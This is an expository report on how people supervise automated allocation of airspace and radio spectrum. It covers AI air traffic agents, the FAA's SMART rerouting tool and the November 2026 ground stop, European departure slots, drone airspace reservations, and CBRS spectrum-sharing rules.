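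In another case, the display didn't help. Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation. The controllers could see every clearance but could not work out the reason for the latest one.

Falcon's display contained more information, but the controllers found its behaviour harder to interpret. Falcon plans an aircraft's route together with the routes of all relevant aircraft, the aircraft relevant to those, and so on, so one turn may depend on a flight several steps removed from it. One controller said the full set of plans "is a lot to interpret".

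The findings are preliminary. The study can't show whether Falcon was harder to follow because its reasoning was more complex or because there was more on the screen, and it didn't compare either agent with and without the display. The controllers only watched, so the study didn't measure how quickly they noticed an error or whether they would have overridden it in time.

### Seeing the reasons, agreeing with the method and trusting the result

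The controllers' comments involve three judgements that designers often treat as one: whether they understand an agent's reasons, whether they agree with its method, and whether they expect it to keep aircraft apart. With the 12-knot gap, the controllers understood Hawk's reason but disagreed with it. Someone can also dislike an agent's method but expect it to keep aircraft apart, or trust an agent with a good record without knowing how it works. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if it doesn't control traffic the way they think it should.

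Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied "strategic conformance", or how closely an automated system's way of solving a problem matches the person's own, separately. In a simulator experiment published in 2016, they showed controllers replays of either their own earlier solutions to conflicts or a colleague's different ones, presented as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, although neither kind came with better reasons. A trial has to vary both agreement and explanation to separate their effects, as the European MAHALO project set out to do with machine-learning advice.

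Conformance may explain part of the difficulty with optimisers. Kent and colleagues write that optimised routes often meet every mathematical requirement but look erratic or robotic to controllers, which reduces trust. Such routes can also be hard to express in standard radio phrases. Controllers expect tidy headings and standard flows, which developers find very hard to write into a cost function. Falcon's low grade for controlling technique is consistent with this.

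Controllers may have good reasons for preferring familiar methods. An orderly flow is easier to monitor, and a colleague who takes over the sector can understand it quickly. But a supervisor who rejects a route because it looks odd may be replacing a correct allocation with a worse one. Software that imitates its supervisor is less likely to be rejected for this reason, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the supervisor. If the two made exactly the same errors, the supervisor would accept every proposal, including the wrong ones, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of good supervision.

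Trust also depends on experience. In Procter and colleagues' study, one controller became more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This loss of trust is appropriate if the failures are real and likely to recur, but it becomes a problem if the controller also rejects the agent's advice in situations it handles well.

The evidence that explanations affect trust is inconclusive, according to *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on what people need from AI systems. The review also found that developers want to know how a model works inside, while the people who use it want information about its results and behaviour. For example, a diagram of Falcon's algorithm would be little use to a controller who needs to know why one aircraft is turning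 left. Many project teams nevertheless hope that explanations will increase trust. TAPAS, a European project on automated and explainable air traffic management, developed ways to make such automation transparent, and CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* suggests that these methods could speed up its use in safety-critical operations.

More trust isn't always better. Theis and colleagues found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase trust, but this information is more valuable to a supervisor as a guide to when not to trust the system. A trial that measures only how much people trust an agent can't show whether an explanation helps them find errors or makes errors look reasonable.

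### Understanding a plan in time

In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues distinguish two uses of information about an AI system. When a decision is urgent, the supervisor needs a display that immediately shows what the system is doing, and longer explanations mainly improve people's understanding for next time. But when there is time to review a decision, such as a diversion around forecast bad weather, a full explanation can affect the decision itself.

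Mallard illustrates how an accurate explanation could come too late for an urgent decision. It links each clearance to the manoeuvre that the clearance is part of and to a condition, such as an aircraft being more than 5 nautical miles from another before it turns. A controller can therefore find out why Mallard issued the clearance. But Mallard repeats its whole cycle every few seconds, so if a controller needs 20 seconds to read a plan, Mallard may have revised it several times by then.

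Another approach is to show controllers the available options instead of a finished plan. A "solution space" display marks which actions are safe, and the controller chooses among them. In 2024 the Maastricht control centre introduced such a display, which shows the headings and speeds that would bring the selected aircraft into conflict with another. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that earlier studies found these displays support controllers effectively. However, the displays don't necessarily make traffic more efficient, and people using them often miss the best solution.

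Zou and colleagues designed a planner that searches the same kind of space automatically. It divides the sector into a grid and marks the points an aircraft can reach in one straight leg without turning more than 60 degrees, entering a closed area or coming within 5 nautical miles of another aircraft. It then picks the point with the lowest estimated total flight time and repeats from there, allowing up to five turns. A controller can inspect the points it considered, the branches between them and the zones it ruled out, and can see which aircraft caused each zone.

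The researchers tested several versions in a simulated sector over the Netherlands. With 20 aircraft at the same flight level, whose direct routes could cross about 100 times, the fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft. It found a conflict-free path for 98.95% of them, with an average delay of about 15 seconds. When it could use only one turn, it succeeded for 91.25%. A slower version succeeded for 99.20% but took 91 milliseconds. The team was aiming for less than 100 milliseconds so that a controller could try alternatives and see the results immediately.

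In the fastest version, about one aircraft in 95 still had no conflict-free path, and a controller would have to handle it. These could be the hardest cases, and the controller would not have been solving the easier ones, which is how the out-of-the-loop problem arises.

The planner can also balance delay against extra distance between aircraft:

cost = *w* × (delay / maximum delay) + (1 − *w*) × (minimum separation / actual separation)

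Suppose the maximum delay is 300 seconds and the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles. Path A delays an aircraft by 15 seconds and passes 5 miles from another aircraft. Path B delays it by 60 seconds and passes 10 miles away. The planner chooses the path with the lower score. If the weight *w* is 0.5, path A scores 0.525 and path B scores 0.35, so it chooses B. If *w* is 0.9, A scores 0.145 and B scores 0.23, so it chooses A. The choice switches when *w* is about 0.77. Zou and colleagues want controllers to be able to adjust this weight. Adjusting it would be a form of rule-setting, and a controller can understand the weight's effect without following the search.

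Inspecting the search doesn't settle who should have priority. The planner plans aircraft paths one at a time, and each must avoid those already planned, so the first aircraft has the most freedom. Zou and colleagues suggest first come, first served, but they also tested random orders. Between the best and worst orders, the share of aircraft with a conflict-free path typically differed by 15 percentage points for one version of the planner and not at all for another. A controller who inspects a detour can see which aircraft forced it, but not whether a different order would have given the detour to another aircraft or avoided it.

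Zou and colleagues did not test the planner with controllers. They call it intrinsically interpretable, meaning that a person can trace its decision process, and state that this is different from people understanding it. They report that the computer finds a path in 3.2 milliseconds, but a supervisor's ability to intervene depends mostly on how long a person needs to judge that path.

### Power grids and railways

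Power grid operators also have to divide a limited resource, the capacity of transmission lines. AI4REALNET, the European project behind the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, covers power grids, railways and air traffic. The framework, which is a design rather than a trial, describes an AI agent that alerts grid operators when it has low confidence in its next action, early enough for them to work out what is happening before they have to take over. Like any alarm triggered by low confidence, it would miss errors that the agent makes confidently.

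The framework also lists four ways AI can support operators: explaining its assistance, letting them explore a problem, requiring them to contribute or reflect, and showing them patterns in their own decisions. Hawk and Falcon's displays offered only explanations. The laboratory experiments on active tasks suggest that requiring a contribution might keep operators more alert, but it also takes time.

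The Learning to Run a Power Network contests, organised by the French grid operator RTE, test whether software can keep a simulated grid running. The programs run without a human operator, so the scores are evidence of how competent the programs are, but not of how well people can supervise them.

More recent work at RTE uses large language models, which makes it closer to current frontier AI than Hawk or Falcon. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes agents that help engineers study how a grid would cope with, for example, the loss of a power line. One agent breaks the question into steps, the engineer checks the plan, and other agents run the simulations and summarise the results. In preliminary tests, an agent completed such a study, including on models of RTE's real grid. The researchers have not yet measured its accuracy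 systematically or evaluated it with engineers.

These studies take place ahead of time, so the engineer can read an explanation before anything happens to the grid. The results are often too large for a language model to process at once, so the software filters out operating limits that the grid is not close to breaching and combines other figures before the model summarises them. The engineer can request the details and export the steps as a program to run again, which makes the work easier to check than a bare recommendation. But someone who reads only the summary could approve a study without noticing that the summary omits an important result.

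Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe German Railway's automatic dispatching assistant and Flatland, a simulator for experiments with learned train routing. They found that railway and air traffic decisions resemble each other more than either resembles decisions about electricity. Methods for displaying relevant aircraft may therefore transfer to trains, where a dispatcher needs to know which other services a delayed train will hold up. But a train can't change altitude to let another pass, so a single decision may delay a whole line of trains, and the set of relevant trains could soon become as hard to read as Falcon's plans.

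## Airspace allocation in operation

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard have controlled only simulated aircraft. In the United States, airliners already fly routes recommended by Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), the FAA's AI-assisted planning system. SMART forecasts congestion, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### How a SMART recommendation becomes a route

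SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. FAA staff use it to see where demand may exceed capacity and to consider changes hours or days ahead, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. The FAA obtained it under a broader 12-year, $875 million contract with the company Air Space Intelligence.

Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Hurt (2026), in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, adds that the airline also receives the proposed reroute and can accept or decline it.

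| Who | How they can change the outcome | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Washington | Hold back a recommendation | Nobody else considers it |
| National command centre | Forward it or not | The flight keeps its existing plan |
| Local managers | Accept or decline | The flight keeps its existing plan |
| Airline | Accept or decline the reroute | The flight keeps its existing plan |
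| Controller | Redirect the aircraft to keep it clear of others | The flight follows the accepted route |

The first four steps are forms of approval, and missing one is fairly harmless because the flight already has a plan. The controller acts last and for a different reason, to keep aircraft apart.

Four approvals can stop many bad recommendations, but only if reviewers check independently. If each reviewer catches 30% of the bad recommendations that reach them, together they stop 76%. If the first catches 30% but the other three trust the earlier reviews and catch only 10% each, the total falls to 49%. Good recommendations also have to pass all four reviews, so if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, about 19% never take effect.

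The reviewers also check only what SMART proposes. If the software fails to detect a sector that is about to overload, someone has to notice the problem by other means.

### The first results

The FAA began limited operations of SMART on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three main airports around Washington. On 10 November it announced that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights there, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day over 50 days, with total savings of 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

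The announcement does not show how much of the saving is due to SMART. Traffic managers rerouted flights around storms long before they had it. If they would have found 60 of the 180 reroutes without SMART, its contribution falls from 10 minutes to 6.7 minutes per rerouted flight.

The averages also cover only the rerouted flights. A flight that leaves one busy sector takes up room in another, and if each reroute delayed two other flights by five minutes, the network as a whole gained nothing. But a flight that leaves a congested sector may also shorten the queue for those behind it, in which case the FAA has understated the benefit.

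The average is harder to interpret because airlines can decline reroutes. An airline has good reason to accept a reroute that saves it 10 minutes, but little reason to accept one that delays it by 5 minutes and saves other airlines 20. The average therefore over-represents reroutes that benefit the rerouted flight. Airlines' freedom to decline may also prevent SMART from achieving some of the largest savings for the network, for much the same reason that airlines resisted earlier methods of reducing total delay.

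An acceptance rate would at least show how often people disagree with the recommendations. The FAA's announcement gave none, but Delta Air Lines told Hurt that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. Delta also said that 29 of its flights accepted reroutes around weather on 4 November. Without the managers' reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the eight refusals were justified or how carefully anyone checked the other 50 recommendations. All 58 had also already passed the specialists and the command centre, so the rate is weak evidence about SMART's raw output.

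The national total had passed 200 flights by 13 November, so those 29 may account for up to a seventh of it. A 50-day trial is short if a few stormy days produce most of the reroutes.

SMART reached the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and analysts could have compared delays there with delays in similar weather in regions still working without it. That comparison is no longer possible once all 22 en route centres use the system. The FAA could still ask managers to record their own plans before they see SMART's, or withhold a random selection of low-stakes recommendations and track what happens to those flights and the flights around them.

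### The dispute over testing and training

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, told Daleo for *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (2026) that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART. Major airlines did take part and largely supported the system. But days before the launch, airlines could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which retells a Politico report. Airlines can decline a reroute, which partly answers that question, but declining one reroute is not the same as leaving the programme.

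The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its complaint also has a practical basis. In the Delft experiment, two controllers exposed a design oversight in only 25 minutes of traffic: the allocator could take flights away from them. Airlines can judge whether a reroute suits their schedules, but they are less likely than controllers to know that a receiving sector becomes hard to work at a certain hour, or that a particular route always needs extra coordination.

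On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to pause SMART around Washington while it answered their questions. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and had heard nothing about staff training. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* lists what they wanted to know, including:

- whether the FAA had formally decided that SMART was ready for service, and had signed the document that sets out its safety risks;
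- whether it had waived or shortened any review to meet the launch date;
- which models SMART uses, how the FAA checked their accuracy, and how they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage;
- whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it, and how the FAA records such decisions.

The last question concerns a gap in the FAA's description of human control. Suppose a manager accepts a plan that sends 12 extra flights through a sector whose controller expects to be overloaded. The controller is still responsible for keeping aircraft apart and can turn individual flights to do so, but it is unclear whether the controller can refuse the plan. If the controller can't, the person who best understands the workload can act only after the traffic has arrived.

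In its launch announcement, the FAA had stressed that staff review every recommendation, that local leaders may decline, and that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. In an email reported in the press on 13 October, the agency added that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the programme. The agency explained who has formal authority, but not how well SMART performs or what a manager should look for before accepting a recommendation. Airways Magazine found no published criteria for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, and no account of how the FAA had assessed local managers' competence with the tool.

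Pope and Ryan both point out that the FAA announced the expansion on 10 November without answering lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. If the 90 days began at launch, they would end on 20 December, 40 days after the announcement. The FAA had earlier planned to start in high-altitude airspace and expand as it validated the process, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. The agency may have been satisfied with its validation by November, but outsiders can't check it without published standards.

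SMART's limited role is the best argument for the FAA's approach. A poor recommendation would usually waste fuel or time, and controllers would still separate the aircraft. But a planning error can also overload a sector, leaving controllers less attention for separating aircraft. This reduces the safety margin, even if the error doesn't cause a collision by itself.

### Blaming SMART for the ground stop

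Three days after the announcement, on the afternoon of Friday 13 November, radar and communications became unreliable at many en route centres. The FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and lifted the stop at 8:15 p.m. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

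People on cable news and social media began to suspect SMART within an hour. America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a newsletter's live tracker, described the timing as the only evidence against it. Nationwide ground stops are so rare that one in the same week as a major software expansion looks like more than coincidence. The timing fitted other possible causes just as well, since Microsoft had had an outage the day before and a technician in Arkansas had installed a router on the FAA's network that same day.

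The symptoms were better evidence. A controller near Chicago told pilots that the facility had lost its radio frequencies and the automation for handing over flights, and losing a planning tool would not obviously cause either. America 2.0 also listed in advance what would change its assessment. An official finding against SMART, a software change that day or a shared network link would strengthen the suspicion, and a named telecommunications fault would weaken it.

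At a briefing that evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected what happened, because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). This was good evidence that SMART had not corrupted the radar displays, but it didn't rule out a shared telecommunications link, and officials were still looking for the underlying cause. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more cautious, saying that investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference.

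By Sunday, Duffy had traced the trouble to Arkansas, where a contractor was replacing copper wires with fibre. Hurt (2026) reports in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* that the possible causes at that stage were a faulty 20-year-old router and an installation mistake.

The fullest explanation came on 1 December, when FAA head Bryan Bedford testified to a House committee. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) gives the sequence:

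1. Technicians tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed.
2. On 13 November they tried again. A flaw in the fibre line made the router hard to configure, but a technician forced the installation through.
3. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the network.
4. Radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres.

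Bedford's account clears SMART of blame much more convincingly than Duffy's denial does, because it offers another cause and a mechanism that fits the symptoms. The flood would still have happened if SMART had been switched off that day.

The two companies involved explain the outage differently. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device, believes that it worked as the installer had configured it, according to Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026). Both accounts may be partly right. Sound fibre, compatible routers, or a technician who stopped when the configuration failed might each have prevented the outage, so what counts as the cause depends on which of the three a person thinks should have been different.

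The outage was in some ways easier to investigate than a disputed allocation would be, because the fault had a location and a date and the outage was obvious to everyone. If SMART sent too many flights through one sector and they all arrived 15 minutes late, the delay would look like many others. The forecast, the specialists, the local manager, the airlines' choices and the weather could each have contributed. To separate these causes, an investigator would need to know what SMART forecast, what each person saw and who accepted the plan. The lawmakers' question about records therefore matters even though SMART played no part in the ground stop.

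People also had to allocate airspace by hand that evening. Officials let medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement depart during the stop, and Duffy said charter flights with 60 to 100 passengers would go before smaller private aircraft as traffic resumed. Controllers, working with intermittent radio and radar, landed the aircraft already in the air. Their success is evidence that they can work through failing equipment, but it doesn't show that FAA planners would manage as well without SMART after years of relying on it.

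### Europe's departure slots

Airlines can't decline a European departure slot as they can a SMART reroute. When EUROCONTROL's CASA program gives a flight a calculated take-off time, the aircraft has to depart between 5 minutes before that time and 10 minutes after it. The slot stands unless somebody changes it, which is the reverse of SMART's default. This lets EUROCONTROL impose delays that benefit the network but that an airline would refuse if it could.

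Because the delays are compulsory, airlines have to be able to accept the rule behind them. Planned order of entry is easy to state, and the message that assigns a slot identifies the regulation that caused the delay. An airline can then ask the local flow manager why the regulation exists, or file a route that avoids the congested airspace. But it can't easily work out why its delay is 23 minutes and not 19, because the length of the delay depends on every other flight in the queue.

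EUROCONTROL's rules exempt some flights from slots, including those carrying heads of state and those on search and rescue, medical evacuation or firefighting missions. National authorities can approve exemptions for certain other flights. Flights that depart from outside the area EUROCONTROL manages don't receive slots either, even if they later enter a congested sector.

Exempt flights still take up capacity. Suppose a sector accepts one flight every three minutes, and an exempt flight enters ahead of 15 others that would have gone before it. Each of the 15 waits three minutes longer, so together they lose the 45 minutes that the exempt flight gains. Most people would accept that delay for an air ambulance, but each exemption also gives other operators a reason to ask for one. The 2010 European Union regulation that set the planned-order rule addresses this by requiring a country to report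 its exemptions if they exceed 0.6% of its annual departures. This requirement is rule-setting because it makes the total visible without interfering in individual decisions.

Slot swaps let airlines account for differences between flights that the planned order doesn't reflect. An airline with two flights delayed by the same regulation can ask EUROCONTROL to exchange their slots, perhaps because one carries many connecting passengers. Two airlines can also swap slots if they have an agreement. Airlines don't have to tell anyone what a minute of delay costs them, so they have no reason to exaggerate it.

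As the three-flight example suggests, swaps are easiest when one airline owns both flights. An airline with 40 flights in a regulation therefore has many more useful swaps than an airline with one, and it benefits more from the rule even though the rule applies equally to both.

### Drones that reserve their own airspace

For small drones, software can take over the airspace reservation as well as the calculation. In July 2024 the FAA authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly drones in the same airspace near Dallas, beyond their pilots' sight. The companies' software exchanges planned routes and keeps the drones apart. The FAA oversees safety, but controllers do not approve individual flights.

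A technical standard that the standards body ASTM published in 2021 sets out how such a system works:

1. The operator's software describes a flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time.
2. It consults a shared directory to find out which other operators have reservations nearby, and gets the details from their software.
3. If a block overlaps an existing reservation of equal or higher priority, the software has to change the route or the time.
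4. If nothing overlaps, it registers the blocks, and later flights of the same priority have to avoid them.

People supervise this process mainly by setting rules. They decide which flights count as high priority, how large the blocks may be and which software may take part. Staff can cancel or divert their own company's drones, but nobody judges which of two companies' requests matters more. If flights have equal priority, the first to register gets the airspace.

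### Hoarding, and a measure of unfair delay

Giving priority to whoever files first rewards operators for reserving early and for reserving more than they need. For example, a narrow corridor might take one drone at a time, for five minutes each, which leaves 12 openings between noon and one o'clock. If a pharmacy company reserves all 12 the night before and uses only 4, a restaurant's drone that is ready at 12:10 has to wait until one o'clock, even though 8 openings go unused.

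The pharmacy company may not intend any harm. It doesn't yet know how many orders will come in, and if reservations are free, it has reason to make extra ones in case it needs them. A rival could do the same to keep competitors out. The register looks identical in both cases, so a supervisor would have to compare reservations with actual flights over weeks to tell them apart.

Each remedy has a drawback. A fee for unused reservations discourages hoarding, but it also penalises an operator that cancels because of high winds. If nobody could reserve more than 15 minutes ahead, the pharmacy company would lose its advantage over the restaurant, but it would also lose the certainty it needs to promise a delivery time. Releasing a block when a drone fails to depart recovers some capacity, though perhaps too late for anyone to use it.

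To detect unfairness, a supervisor first needs to decide what to measure. Total delay is misleading because a busy operator delays itself, for example when its drones queue for its own landing pads. Airbus has therefore proposed measuring the delay beyond what an operator would face alone:

excess delay = delay in shared traffic − delay with only that operator's flights

Suppose a large operator's flights wait 6 minutes on average in shared traffic and would wait 5 minutes if it had the airspace to itself. A small operator's flights wait 4 minutes and would not wait at all if it had the airspace to itself. The large operator's flights wait longer, but sharing adds only 1 minute to each of them on average, compared with 4 minutes for the small operator's. The measure is nearly the reverse of a VCG payment, because it shows the delay that others impose on an operator rather than the cost that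 the operator imposes on others.

In the corridor, the restaurant's drone has an excess delay of 50 minutes and the pharmacy company's flights have none, so the measure would alert a supervisor to the problem. But the figures would be the same if the pharmacy company had flown all 12 times. Excess delay shows which operators wait when they share airspace, but the supervisor still needs usage records to tell hoarding from heavy demand.

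The measure also depends on a simulation, since nobody observes how an operator would have done alone. Like dominant resource fairness, it ignores urgency unless someone adds weights. A restaurant that gives up on drones after a few bad weeks records no delay, so a supervisor should also count requests that operators withdraw.

### US rules for drone traffic

Wing and Zipline needed individual approvals for their Dallas flights. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing this case-by-case process with general rules, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The rules would require operators to check their planned flights against one another's before departure, and the FAA would certify the companies that provide the software for these checks.

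It would also let an operator replace the pilot for each aircraft with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who monitor highly automated flights and step in when necessary. A flight coordinator could bring the restaurant's drone home but could not make the pharmacy company release a block it isn't using. That would require a rule on unused reservations or an agreement between the two companies.

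## Spectrum, bandwidth and computing allocation in operation

Drone operators can register a flight minutes or hours before it departs, but radios, network links and computing clusters need decisions within minutes, seconds or milliseconds. There are also far too many of these decisions for anyone to approve one at a time. People therefore supervise these systems mainly by setting rules in the form of tiers, limits and quotas.

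### Three tiers in one radio band

In the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), US Navy radars share the frequencies from 3,550 to 3,700 MHz with broadband companies, factories and schools. Software called a Spectrum Access System (SAS) decides which radios may transmit, on which channel and at what power. Private companies run these systems under rules set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

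| Tier | Who is in it | Protection from interference |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Navy radars and some satellite ground stations | From both lower tiers |
| Priority access | Companies with ten-year county licences | From the free tier and from each other |
| General access | Anyone eligible who has a certified radio, with no licence to buy | None |

A SAS is mostly rule-based. It uses standard models to predict interference and applies priorities that people wrote in advance. The band has 15 channels, and priority licences can cover at most seven of them in any county, so the free tier has at least eight when no radar is active.

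The priority tier deals with hoarding better than the drone registers do. The federal rules in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2026) protect a licence holder only around radios it has registered and put into service. Elsewhere in the county, free users may transmit on its channels. A radio also loses its protection after seven days out of contact. A similar rule in the drone corridor would have released the pharmacy company's eight unused openings. But the CBRS rule requires only contact, so a licence holder could still keep others away with radios that check in but carry almost no traffic.

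### From a request to a cleared channel

*SAS-Assisted Coexistence-Aware Dynamic Channel Assignment in CBRS Band* (2018) lists the messages that a radio and a SAS exchange. They amount to four steps:

1. The radio registers. It reports its location to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, its antenna height and the tier it wants, among other details.
2. It asks which channels are available where it is.
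3. It requests a grant, which is permission to use a channel up to a certain power. The SAS adds the interference the radio would cause to the interference from other radios, and checks the total against the limits for protected users.
4. It sends regular "heartbeat" messages to renew its permission. If it loses contact, the permission lapses and it has to stop transmitting.

Suppose the limit at a protected site is 10 units of interference and existing radios cause 8. A new radio that would add 3 must use less power or a different channel. With the fourth step, nothing dangerous happens if the next message never arrives, a protection that Hawk's clearances lacked in the NATS exam.

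Sensors along the coast detect Navy radars and alert the SAS, which then has 300 seconds to confirm that the affected radios have stopped or moved to a free channel. A radio may take up to 60 seconds to carry out an instruction, so the software has as little as 240 seconds to work out and send its instructions. If a radar affected 2,000 radios and a person spent 40 seconds checking each one, the review would take about 22 hours.

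*zkSAS* (2026) describes the standard "move list", which the SAS uses to suspend the radios that cause the most interference and leave the rest running. Suppose four radios cause 6, 3, 2 and 1 units of interference at a radar that tolerates 10. The total is 12, so the SAS suspends the first radio, which leaves 6. Suspending only the second would have left 9, which is also within the limit, and would have been better if the first radio served a hospital and the second a car park. But the rule ranks radios only by interference, regardless of their use.

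Someone who loses a channel this way may find it hard to check the decision. The standard calculation estimates a range of possible interference, and the list can vary with the estimate. Researchers whose data the Department of Commerce publishes propose using fixed upper and lower bounds instead, so that the same inputs always produce the same list. *zkSAS* applies zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could show a SAS followed its rules without revealing confidential data about radars or rival networks.

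### Certification and complaints

The FCC supervises the companies that run the software more than the grants they issue. Each company needs a five-year certification. In March 2026 the FCC renewed Key Bridge Wireless's certification until March 2031, after consulting the Department of War and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's spectrum. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce Certification Renewal* (2026) requires a company to show that any new or modified feature complies with the rules before using it. The FCC may demand further tests and can revoke a certification at any time if the company breaks the rules.

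The FCC approves software versions rather than individual allocations. One approval may affect hundreds of thousands of later grants, so the FCC can spend weeks on it without delaying any radio. However, an error that the tests miss also affects all those grants.

The right to complain depends on the tier. Incumbents can report interference or ask for more protection, and the SAS operator must respond promptly. Anyone can challenge inaccurate data, such as a wrong antenna height, and the operator must verify, correct or remove it. But free users have no right to protection from one another. If a neighbour using the same channel weakens a factory's signal, the factory has no claim to the channel, and the two are expected under the rules to cooperate.

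Radar suspensions are harder to contest. A SAS must keep most records for at least 60 months, but separate retention policies govern the information it receives about federal transmissions, and it may not store information that reveals a military system's movements. A factory can find out that it lost its channel at 14:05, but it may never find out why, because the rules deliberately keep the decision opaque to protect the Navy.

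### How well the sharing works

The strongest evidence is the number of users. NTIA's *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data* (2024) counted 400,403 active radios in July 2024, up from about 130,000 in April 2021. Nearly half were in counties where radar protection can restrict them. During 2023, operators added 46,583 radios in those counties and 31,482 in all other counties, so the risk of suspension evidently didn't deter them. A report that CBRS supporters commissioned put the total at more than 442,000 by June 2026.

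Most of this use is on the free tier. Neenan (2026) reports in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* that 96.3% of radios used it in July 2026. Many of these radios also have priority grants.

Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* summarises a panel at which a cable industry representative said that users had shared the band with the Navy without a single case of interference. That is encouraging, but a system that switches off far more radios than necessary would have the same record. The early rules were probably too cautious, because they assumed that every radio always transmitted at full power. According to New America's *CBRS 2.0 FAQ*, industry and federal agencies agreed in 2024 on a model that uses average activity instead. If radios transmit half the time, for example, their average interference is half of what the old model assumed, and twice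 as many fit under the same limit. The SAS operators tested the change and the FCC approved it before it took effect. A supervisor could not have achieved this by reviewing grants, because each refusal under the old model followed the rules of the time.

Independent measurements are only partly public. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders and Schumann, 2026) describes a network of government sensors around Norfolk, San Diego and Camp Pendleton. It reports that the project measured the whole process of clearing radios for federal users, but gives no times. The sensors check each channel about every 90 seconds, or roughly three times within the 300-second deadline. This can reveal a SAS that misses the deadline by several minutes, but not one that misses it by ten seconds.

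Free users need to know how often they will lose their channel and for how long. At two free-tier sites in San Diego, Chakraborty and Rao, in *On Reliability of CBRS Communications near U.S. Navy Installations in San Diego*, estimated this with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. If a radio has probability *a* of losing its channel in any minute and probability *b* of getting it back, then in the long run

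availability = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 1% and *b* = 10%, the channel is available 91% of the time, and a typical outage lasts 10 minutes. With *a* = 0.1% and *b* = 1%, availability is the same, but a typical outage lasts 100 minutes. A warehouse that can operate offline for 15 minutes could work through a typical outage in the first case but would have to stop in the second.

### Disputes over power levels and a departing operator

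The main disputes are over the rules rather than individual grants. Mobile carriers prefer exclusive licences that allow higher power, so that each tower's signal reaches further. Verizon, which spent nearly $2 billion on priority licences in 2020, has proposed a new class of much more powerful CBRS radios. AT&T has suggested moving existing users elsewhere and auctioning the band. Manufacturers, cable companies and small internet providers oppose both ideas, because stronger signals would enlarge the areas where those who use the band for free could lose access.

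In Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026), Andy Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped create CBRS, objects to higher power limits because neither the FCC's rules nor the SAS standards deal with the interference a strong transmitter can cause to users of the neighbouring channel. If the FCC raised the limits and changed nothing else, each new grant could pass all its checks and still disrupt a neighbour, with no errors in the logs.

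The FCC asked for comments on changes to the band in August 2024 and had issued no decision by May 2026. A 2025 budget law also requires it to auction 800 MHz of spectrum and doesn't exempt CBRS, though a former FCC official said in February that the auction idea had little momentum. The decision is difficult partly because there is no agreed measure of success. Arpan Sura, an adviser to the FCC's chairman, doubts that the number of radios shows how much people use the band. He asked the Technology Policy Institute's panel for better benchmarks, but none of the panellists had a definitive answer. The SAS operators hold detailed coverage data that could help, but they haven't published it.

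Uncertainty about the rules can lower what bidders pay for shared spectrum. Bidders for CBRS licences paid about 22 cents per megahertz for each person covered, compared with 73 to 74 cents in a nearby band. Paroma Sanyal, an economist on the panel, attributes the gap more to doubts about how the tiers and interference rules would work in practice than to sharing itself.

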